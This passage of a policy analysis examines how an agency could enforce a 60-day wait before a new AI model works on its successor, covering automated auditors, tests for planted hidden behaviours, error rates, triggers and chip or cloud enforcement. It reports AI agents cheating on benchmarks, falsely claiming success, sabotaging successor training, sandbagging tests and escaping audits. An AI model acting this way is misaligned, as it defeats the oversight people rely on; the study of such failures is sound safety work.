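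The format of the records also mattered. Queen and colleagues repeated the test on records from two other AI research systems, and the auditors did worse. One report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% when it was 44.3%. The auditors missed this in three of six audits because the summary only referred to another file that held the true figure. Another report left out a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The 60-day agency could reduce such misses by prescribing how developers link each job to its plan, code and results.

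Auditors can also help people who would otherwise read the code themselves. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and the code. With groups this small, the size of the advantage is uncertain. An audit agent also found a violation that nobody had planted, by tracing a set of predictions back to test data that the research system had downloaded against instructions.

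Results are weaker when the auditor has to recognise improper conduct in an agent's logs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5-based detector that searched 2,385 records of AI agents taking tests. On 53 records that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 cases in which an agent had copied an answer from a source instead of working it out. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 records in which the agent had derived the answer itself (17%). Its precision was 94%, with 29 of 31 flags correct, largely because most of the labelled records contained cheating. The 60-day agency should not expect most of its own records to contain cheating.

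An agent's own account of its work can mislead an auditor too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases in which AI agents claimed to have completed tasks they had failed. AI judges tended to accept confident claims whether or not the task had succeeded. The 60-day agency's auditor should therefore give more weight to changed files and executed commands than to the model's end-of-session summary, which may describe a change to the successor as a routine safety fix.

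### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Automated auditors could also help people examine the new model itself during the 60 days. The auditors would look for behaviour that the developer didn't intend, such as a tendency to put flaws into code that trains other models. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it without saying what it is.

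In an early test with human investigators, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of researchers found it. Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI investigator, which succeeded in only 13% of runs under realistic conditions because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the company ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In a separate test, another Anthropic agent, designed to hold hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

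One model is too few to generalise from, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and then trained them all not to confess. Some secretly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and others introduced exploitable flaws when writing the scoring rules for training other AI systems. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

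The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best result was 58.0%, with a tool that used a second model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue. Success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. The hardest targets had learned from examples of the behaviour and then gone through the stronger form of training against confession. The average success rate on these targets was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

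Better tools often failed to help because the investigator used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never tried it. Other tools gave it false leads. In one case, the target's hidden behaviour was to write code containing the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A tool that reads a model's internal states pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

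A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted through narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Their success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every target had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. If an agency delayed a model on the basis of any one of the ten guesses, it would delay every model.

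In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would notice a model that sabotaged the company's work on later versions of Claude. They trained three models to do this, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to work out which models were which, and got all five right.

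The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but that information was lost when it combined thousands of notes. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The 60-day agency could miss the few incriminating jobs in the same way if its auditor reported only a monthly average, so it should ask for the worst cases. The experiment was unusual in that the harmless models behaved erratically, which hid the saboteurs' conduct in the averages. All three would have stood out when compared with an ordinary Claude model. But a saboteur that hid its behaviour would have been harder for both the agent and the researcher to find.

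### Rare violations and false alarms

Most of these tests use many violations and few innocent cases. The 60-day agency would face the opposite. Suppose that developers run 100,000 research jobs a month, of which 20 break the rule, and that the auditor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted jobs:

True flags: 20 × 0.95 = 19

False flags: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are real: 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

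The auditor classifies 99% of jobs correctly, but 98% of its flags are false alarms. In general, if a fraction p of jobs are violations, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are real is pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, this share depends mainly on f. For half of the agency's flags to be real, the auditor could raise a false alarm on only about one permitted job in 5,000.

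Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable therefore depends on what the auditor is judging. In a sample law, O'Keefe and Frazier set a 1% limit on both false positives and false negatives for a tool that would determine whether a model is dangerous enough for export rules to cover. If the tool judged 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, it would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about one. With 100,000 research jobs a month, the same error rates would produce about a thousand false accusations each month.

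The agency can send the flags to a second stage of review. If officials spend half an hour on each, 1,019 flags take about 510 hours, or the time of three or four full-time staff, which a national agency could provide. But reviewers would see more than 50 false alarms for every violation, so one who cleared every case without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The agency could add cases with known answers to check that reviewers were still paying attention.

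A second automated auditor could screen the flags before officials review them. If it had the same error rates as the first auditor and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 18 of the 19 real flags and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Officials would then have 28 cases a month, most of them real, and could spend a day on each. One more violation would be missed, but the agency could partly offset this by making the initial screening more sensitive. If that stage caught 99% of violations with 5% false alarms, the second auditor would pass on about 19 real cases and 50 false ones.

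Some evidence suggests that agents investigating large sets of records do better than a single pass at these error rates would, but they still raise many false alarms. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulated the activity records of two companies and hid signs of attacks among large amounts of irrelevant data. Five kinds of AI agent found 82–88% of what they were looking for, but 28–39% of what they reported was wrong. The authors work for a security company, Legion Security. The proportion of wrong reports would also change in a real company with more or fewer attacks. Still, if an agency imposed penalties directly on reports this unreliable, about a third of the penalties would fall on permitted jobs.

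### When two auditors make the same mistake

A second auditor helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the original one. Suppose the agency runs two auditors on every job and investigates if either raises a flag. Each misses 5% of violations. If the misses are independent, both auditors miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of violations. If the misses correlate, the chance that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

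Here m is the miss rate of each auditor and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.026, or about 2.6%. That is better than the 5% that one auditor misses, but about ten times the 0.25% that two independent auditors would both miss.

Correlated false alarms do even more damage when the agency uses the second auditor to confirm flags:

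| Arrangement | True flags a month | False flags a month | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Second auditor must agree, independent errors | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Second auditor must agree, errors correlated at 0.5 | 18.5 | 505 | 3.5% |

If the two auditors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second auditor only halves their number. That correlation is plausible because both auditors would read the same logs and apply the same vague exemption. If one language model misclassifies a permitted experiment as work on a successor, another may well do the same. Neither auditor can find a session that the developer has deleted.

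Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the agency replaced both of its auditors with better ones, each would make fewer mistakes, but the two might have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common.

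The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r in the formula measures how strongly one auditor's errors predict the other's. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring r when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the two models' differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which would make all the models look wrong in the same direction. Neither test involved auditing, so the agency would have to measure r for its own auditors.

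Majority voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of the majority's lower score. A single auditor that disagrees with the rest may be a more useful signal to the agency than the majority's answer, and the agency could send those cases to a person instead of letting the majority decide.

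### Buying the auditor from a company it audits

The 60-day agency regulates the companies that make the most capable language models. The experiments above relied on the same few companies. Sheshadri and colleagues used an Anthropic model as their investigator, and Queen and colleagues used OpenAI models as auditors. An agency that wanted the most capable auditor available would probably have to buy it from a developer it supervises.

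This could bias the findings even if the supplier did nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and compared the grades with the correct answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. In several cases this overrating was especially large for models from the grader's own company. The graders also underrated more accurate models. If the agency used a developer's older model to audit its new one, the auditor might accept a mistaken explanation because it shared the new model's misconception, and might flag legitimate work that it didn't understand.

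A dishonest supplier could also train the model to be lenient towards the supplier's own code, change the model in an update, or withdraw it during a dispute. It could use the model to practise passing audits, too. O'Keefe and Frazier note that someone could use an automated test for dangerous biological abilities as a reward signal to train a model to score higher on it. Similarly, a developer with a copy of the agency's auditor could rewrite its research plans and logs until the auditor passed them.

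The agency could protect itself against some of this by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, keeping its instructions and thresholds secret, and never letting a company's model be the only judge of that company's records. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving compliance tools only when several suppliers offer them, mainly to keep prices down, but this would also make it easier to replace a supplier. The agency wouldn't need any supplier's permission to use a model whose weights are public, but developers could practise against it too. Since accurate models from different companies still share errors, using two suppliers wouldn't guarantee independent judgement.

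Checks that don't rely on a language model are less likely to repeat an AI auditor's mistakes. A program that compares dates, or adds up the compute each job used, won't misread a research plan as a language model might. It can't judge the exemption, but it can catch a job that has no plan or one that used ten times the declared compute. An experienced researcher who reads the records of a few dozen jobs from start to finish may notice a kind of violation that none of the auditors' questions covered.

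To estimate how many violations its auditors miss, the agency would have to plant violations of its own and count how many get past both auditors. Random checks of unflagged jobs would find too few real ones. In the example, a single auditor misses one violation a month among about 99,000 unflagged jobs, so reading 1,000 of them at random would give only a 1% chance of finding it. If the agency planted 300 violations and each auditor missed 5% of them, it could expect about one to get past both auditors if their errors were independent, and about eight if their errors correlated at 0.5.

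## Rules that turn a finding into a consequence

If the 60-day agency's auditor reports that a new model rewrote its successor's training filter on day 12, somebody still has to decide what happens to the developer. A trigger is a rule that sets the consequence in advance. It has to specify what the agency measures, who measures it, the threshold, the consequence, how long the consequence lasts, and what ends it.

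Proposals often leave some of this out. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were proven. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so a company that reached the limit wouldn't know who could stop it or for how long. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how "pacing" AI would work. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

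### The 60-day rule as a trigger

| Part | What the rule could specify | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Days since the new model finished training, and the jobs it has worked on | When training finishes, if the developer keeps updating the model |
| Threshold | One non-exempt job on a successor before day 60 | Which jobs are exempt, and how much help counts |
| Who measures | The agency, from the developer's register and logs | Who settles a dispute about missing logs |
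| Consequence | The job stops and the wait starts again | What happens to code the model has already written |
| Duration | 60 days from the end of the violation | Whether a trivial breach costs as much as a serious one |
| Condition for lifting | 60 days without another violation, or a successful appeal | Whether the agency can extend the wait if tests of the model go badly |

The end of training is harder to establish than it looks, because developers go on adjusting a model after the main training run to fix faults or add skills. If every adjustment restarted the clock, a developer would have a reason to delay fixing a safety fault until day 60. If adjustments never restarted it, a developer could register a half-finished model, wait 60 days, and then finish it. The agency could restart the clock only when an update raises the model's test scores by a set amount, but that would require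 a reliable measure of capability. The waiting period would then lose one of its attractions, which is that it needs little more than a calendar and a log.

It is also unclear what counts as using a model to develop its successor. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes two ways around a related rule and would forbid both. A company could have an outside firm generate training data with its model and send the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' sessions. The 60-day rule has another gap, because it binds only the model's developer. If the developer releases the model on day 10, a competitor could use it for its own research that day.

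### Separating safety research from capability research

The exemption for safety research is the hardest part to write. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their research than regulators do and most projects probably mix the two. For example, teaching models not to cheat on their training tests makes them both safer and more capable.

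The agency could accept the purpose stated in the research plan that the developer filed, but a developer can write a safety purpose for almost any experiment. It could instead judge an experiment by its effect. In one version that the AI Futures Project considers, auditors would estimate how much a company would gain by building the results into its frontier models. This fits the rule's aim better, but the auditors would have to predict the value of unfinished research.

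The group's preferred solution is to require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, which avoids the need to classify it. A company that did capability research under that label would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. The requirement would initially cover about 5% of a company's compute, so that little harm would follow if all of it went to capability research. If the arrangement worked, the share would rise to perhaps 25%. Companies could withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions.

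The group acknowledges that companies might keep their production code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they actually use. The 60-day rule has another problem, because publishing an improvement may help every other developer build its own successor faster, even though it removes the original developer's private advantage.

A narrower exemption would be easier to check. The agency could let people and older models test the new model, but bar the new model from doing research of any kind. The agency would then only need to know who did the work, not the purpose of it. Safety researchers would be unable to use the best model for 60 days, though they would still have its predecessor. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its own waiting period, but would drop the exemptions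 if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

### Compute caps and capability thresholds

Several laws already use amounts of training compute to decide which models they cover. O'Keefe and Frazier list thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. These thresholds are easy to state but go out of date. In 2023 a run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, and as compute gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed the threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, was meant to prevent this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Neither the compute threshold nor the cost threshold solves the problem that reasoning models' abilities are harder to predict from training compute.

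The AI Futures Project would cap the compute that companies use for research. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group thinks the American government could impose with almost no preparation. The 5% would still allow a lot of small-scale research. The developer with 20,000 chips in the earlier example could use that share to run about 2,000 experiments of 10^21 operations every 60 days. The cap would mainly limit large training runs and the large tests that show which ideas work.

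In September 2026, Amodei considered a cap of this kind, along with an alternative in which the government would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safety and security. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers, and by then he preferred capability thresholds. According to Parekh, he did so because thresholds reward companies for making models safer, whereas a cap only slows them down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposed no values. Regulators could also block training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh considers the combination close to a licence to train, and the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

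An agency would need an accurate measurement to justify stopping a company, and current measurements are rough. In November the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a law halted training once the pace of progress had doubled, this estimate couldn't establish whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. The estimate also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

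OpenAI has proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Companies can calculate it precisely, but it leaves out everything a model learns later. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives similar figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, so a perplexity threshold fixed in 2023 would have missed nearly all of it.

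Developers could also train their models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and by having automated auditors search the developer's records for signs that it was trained to underperform.

### Missing safety evidence

With a cap or a threshold, the regulator has to find that a company exceeded it. The law could instead require the company to show that its work is safe enough, and withdraw permission if the company can't. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over the coming period. The government would average the estimates and require every company to stay below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

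That maximum is extremely high, as the group admits. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% comes from an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and regulation reduces it to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.

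The group still regards a risk limit as the best kind of trigger, if governments can run it well, because it rewards the right response to each danger. A company that catches its model trying to pass its hidden goals on to its successor should withdraw the model, but a compute cap gives the company no particular reason to do so. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to choose slower but safer designs.

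The weakness is that the assessors' estimates are opinions. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own policy.

| Trigger | What the agency must establish | Main weakness |
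|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | How much compute went to research | Small experiments fit under the cap |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Measurements are rough, and models can underperform |
| Waiting period | When training ended and what the model did next | The start date and the safety exemption are open to dispute |
| Missing safety evidence | Whether the developer's case for safety is good enough | The answer depends on the assessor |

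### How long to wait

As a trial, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after an advanced model finishes training before using it in research to improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). For the law, Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt. The wait would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors, so a developer might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

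Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. On that trend, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 41% in 60 days and 67% in 90 days, and reaches nearly five times its starting value in nine months. These figures roughly indicate how far each wait would leave a developer's research models behind its newest one, although the real gap would vary because new models arrive in jumps.

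A fourteen-day delay is too short to hold research back much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. It also reports that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The trial could also show whether a company can keep a model out of its research while using it for other things, which the 60-day agency would need to know.

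A waiting period has a political advantage over a cap. If AI doesn't speed up research much, a company loses little by using an older model while it waits, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming have less reason to object. The wait slows development most when AI is making research go fastest.

Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. A waiting period doesn't answer their objection, because it slows each step towards such AI without setting a point where development must stop.

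### Duties that begin when compliance is cheap

A trigger can also determine when a law takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a safety law now but the duties begin only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Experts now have to test for this largely by hand, which a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to.

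Under the sample clause, the law takes effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool meets certain conditions. The tool must be able to determine whether the law covers a model, meet set error rates, and produce a summary that people can easily check. Every affected company must also be able to buy it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The price cap would limit costs for every company, whereas compute thresholds only ensure that the companies paying the costs are rich. Software firms would also know that a market for such tools was coming.

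O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability might arrive before the cheap tool, in which case the law would start too late. They also expect that a tool's savings for companies will be hard to measure. The Secretary, who makes that judgment, is a political appointee, and the sample clause sets no deadline, so a company that wanted to avoid the law could lobby the Secretary to do nothing. A legislature could guard against this by setting a date on which the duties begin whether or not a tool exists.

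Delaying a duty until automation makes compliance cheap would suit the record-keeping duties in the 60-day rule but not the wait itself. Automation can't shorten the wait, so the wait might never take effect. The agency also couldn't enforce the wait without the records, so both would have to start at the same time.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Automatic triggers are fast, which matters more for deciding that AI has reached a danger point than for responding to a single violation of the 60-day rule. The AI Futures Project warns against waiting to slow development until AI can fully automate software engineering. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached that point, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind.

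A fixed rule is also more credible. A developer can doubt that an official would halt a project worth billions of dollars, but if the halt is automatic, the developer has to plan for it. Stock exchanges likewise suspend trading automatically after large falls. A fixed rule also leaves less room for pressure on officials. A compute cap applies to all frontier companies, and if an official ignores a breach, investigators can prove it more easily than they could prove bias in a risk assessment. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for a similar reason, to avoid what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions.

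The risk of wrongful stops depends on whether an auditor's flag takes effect automatically. Even with two independent auditors, the earlier example produced about 10 false accusations a month. If each one restarted the 60-day waiting period, and they were spread randomly across five developers, each developer would face an average of four every 60 days and have about a 2% chance of completing a waiting period without one. A rule meant to delay a model's use in research for two months would in practice forbid it. The agency could avoid this by requiring an official to confirm a violation before the clock restarts, and by attaching only minor consequences to an unconfirmed flag, such as a duty to preserve the logs.

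Gaming and stale thresholds are harder to fix, because developers can see what to stay under once a threshold is published. If the agency revises the threshold often, companies can't plan around it and will lobby over every revision, but without frequent revision it may end up like the perplexity threshold, precise but measuring the wrong thing. Karnofsky (2024) argued for frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He described AI companies' "if-then commitments", which tie a safety measure to a capability, as first attempts that were often vague and thinly justified. He argued that companies should try them out and fix the problems they find, since waiting for mature research could take decades.

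A company that can revise the trigger that binds it can also remove the consequence, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may be overtaken. But the new policy removed the pledge for close races, where it was most needed because companies are then most tempted to cut corners.

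Karnofsky's argument allows for revisions like this one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule had become expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei himself thinks self-regulation is insufficient, because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger everyone. The new waiting period has the same weakness as the old pledge, since Anthropic presents its current measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

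Voluntary restraint still has some value. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though it said no safety incident had prompted the delay. It moved staff to security work, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. No outside rule required the company to do any of this.

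Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good trigger for automated AI research. In a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked such automation as a serious or primary risk, but respondents were sceptical about defining effective red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. Vaguer red lines can be too easy to satisfy. A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety held that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but an engineer who approves a thousand lines of code without reading them arguably complies.

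These doubts count against any particular number, but leaving the decision to officials doesn't remove the need for one. An official who decides case by case still has to settle how much automation is too much, probably during a crisis and under pressure from the company's lawyers. Bodkin and colleagues also find that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit that work. Bodkin and colleagues would let the research continue only if staff understand it.

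Amodei's waiting period combines a fixed rule with discretion, because the law would set the initial length and an agency could extend it. If the agency couldn't shorten the wait, companies would gain nothing by lobbying it for an early release, though they could still lobby against an extension. The 60-day agency could handle its safety exemption similarly, by letting tests on a published list go ahead at once and requiring an official's approval for any other use of the new model in research. An overworked official would then delay some useful safety research, but forbidden work couldn't go ahead just because the official hadn't reviewed it.

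## Enforcement that needs no new decision

Even when a trigger sets the consequence in advance, an official may have to issue the order, and the developer has to obey it. An agency can rely less on the official and the developer by issuing permits that expire. The developer's chips, cloud account or research systems then stop working when the permit expires, unless someone renews it.

The right mechanism depends on which activity has to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restricting training from restricting inference (running a trained model) and post-training (adjusting a model after its main training). Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Under the 60-day rule, the new model exists from the first day, and the agency has to prevent the model from doing one kind of work while it does others.

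### Chips that need a licence

A chip could enforce its own permit in four steps:

1. The agency writes a licence for that chip, allowing a set number of operations, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built in, and rejects any licence it has used before.
3. The chip counts its operations as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until it receives a new licence.

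At 40% utilisation, a chip capable of 10^15 operations a second performs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week. If the agency issued one week's allowance at a time, a busy chip would stop within a week of its last licence.

A remote "kill switch", by contrast, deactivates a chip when a message arrives. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, this assumes that outsiders can reach the hardware, which may not be true. An operator could defeat the switch by disconnecting the chip from the network, whereas a licensed chip would still stop because no new licence would arrive.

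The agency would hold the key that signs licences, and the manufacturer would hold the key that authorises updates to the chip's built-in software. The manufacturer's key matters just as much, because an update could remove the licence check.

The main drawback is that an expired licence stops everything on the chip, including customers' work and any software that monitors the developer's own agents. That might be an appropriate response to a developer that hides a data centre or refuses access to its logs, but it is too broad a response to one forbidden research job. Licensing for AI chips is also still only a design. It could use the same secure keys and start-up checks as attestation, and would share attestation's weakness against states.

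### Cloud services that withdraw access

Cloud companies already control access to rented chips with accounts and passwords. To enforce a permit requirement, a provider could give each customer a pass that lasts an hour and check the agency's register before issuing the next one. A customer whose permit had lapsed would lose access within an hour. The provider would still control access to the chips, and the agency would control only the customer's entry in the register.

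Most of the technology exists, since providers can already suspend accounts. The legal duty to consult a register would be new. If the register went offline, the provider would need a rule on whether to keep issuing passes. A developer could avoid the cut-off by copying its model to another provider or using its own data centre.

Withdrawing access to a model can cut off permitted users along with forbidden ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. That suspension followed a government order, but an automatic cut-off would have the same problem without a way to separate the two groups. The 60-day agency would need developers to build that separation beforehand.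 The new model might have one account for serving customers and another for research, with only the second depending on a permit.

### Approval before each action

An agency could also require approval before a job starts, so that it doesn't have to stop the job later. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) models such a system on how institutions supervise doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely but could not carry out certain actions itself.

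Applied to the 60-day rule, the system would work like this:

1. The new model declares a research job to a program called the hub. The hub gives the job a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The model collects signed statements from independent sources. The model register states how many days have passed since training ended, and the agency's planning office states whether an official has approved the job as safety research.
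3. The hub checks the signatures and confirms that every statement carries the job's identifier and hasn't expired. It then applies a fixed rule, and refuses the job if any required evidence is missing.
4. If the rule permits the job, the hub starts it or issues a narrow permit for it, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A short rule could allow the job if 60 days have passed, if the job is a test on the agency's published list, or if an official has approved its plan. The model can't forge the evidence, because each source signs with its own key. It also can't reuse an earlier approval, because the identifier wouldn't match.

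Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept whose examples are software deployment and medical prescribing, not AI research. He considers the method unsuitable for large numbers of routine actions because collecting several statements takes time. The 100,000 research jobs a month in the earlier example come to about two a minute. Software could handle that rate if the hub checked each job rather than every command within it.

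Several weaknesses remain. The hub can confirm that the register signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. Facts can change between the check and the action, which is why the statements expire. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. For example, a developer might run ten tests from the published list and combine the results into a better way of training the successor. The developer also owns the research computers, so it could start a job without consulting the hub. The agency would then have to look for missing sessions in the records again.

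### Chips that can't practically train new models

Hardware could also make a forbidden activity impractical from the start. An inference-only chip, for example, could run a model to answer questions but would restrict the further calculations needed to train it. Those calculations work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, whereas answering a question leaves the weights unchanged.

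In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed using such chips for a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody used them for frontier training, and phase them out as replacements arrived. People could keep using existing models during the pause. Three of the researchers, writing in Mint, added that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for declared research.

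This would take effect over the years it takes to replace the old chips. Nobody would need to hold a key to prevent training, because the governments that supervise the factories would have control. The restriction would also hold if a chip lost its connection. But if a chip has a model's weights built in and the model later turns out to be dangerous, the owner can't fix the weights with an update, so someone has to disconnect the chip.

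Early versions of the hardware exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Canadian company Taalas with the weights of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, etched into the silicon. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens a second per user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no one had tested this independently when the article appeared. The model's behaviour can still be changed to some extent, because the chip has memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. OpenAI also has an inference chip, made with Broadcom and described in TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, but it is meant to improve efficiency, not to prevent training.

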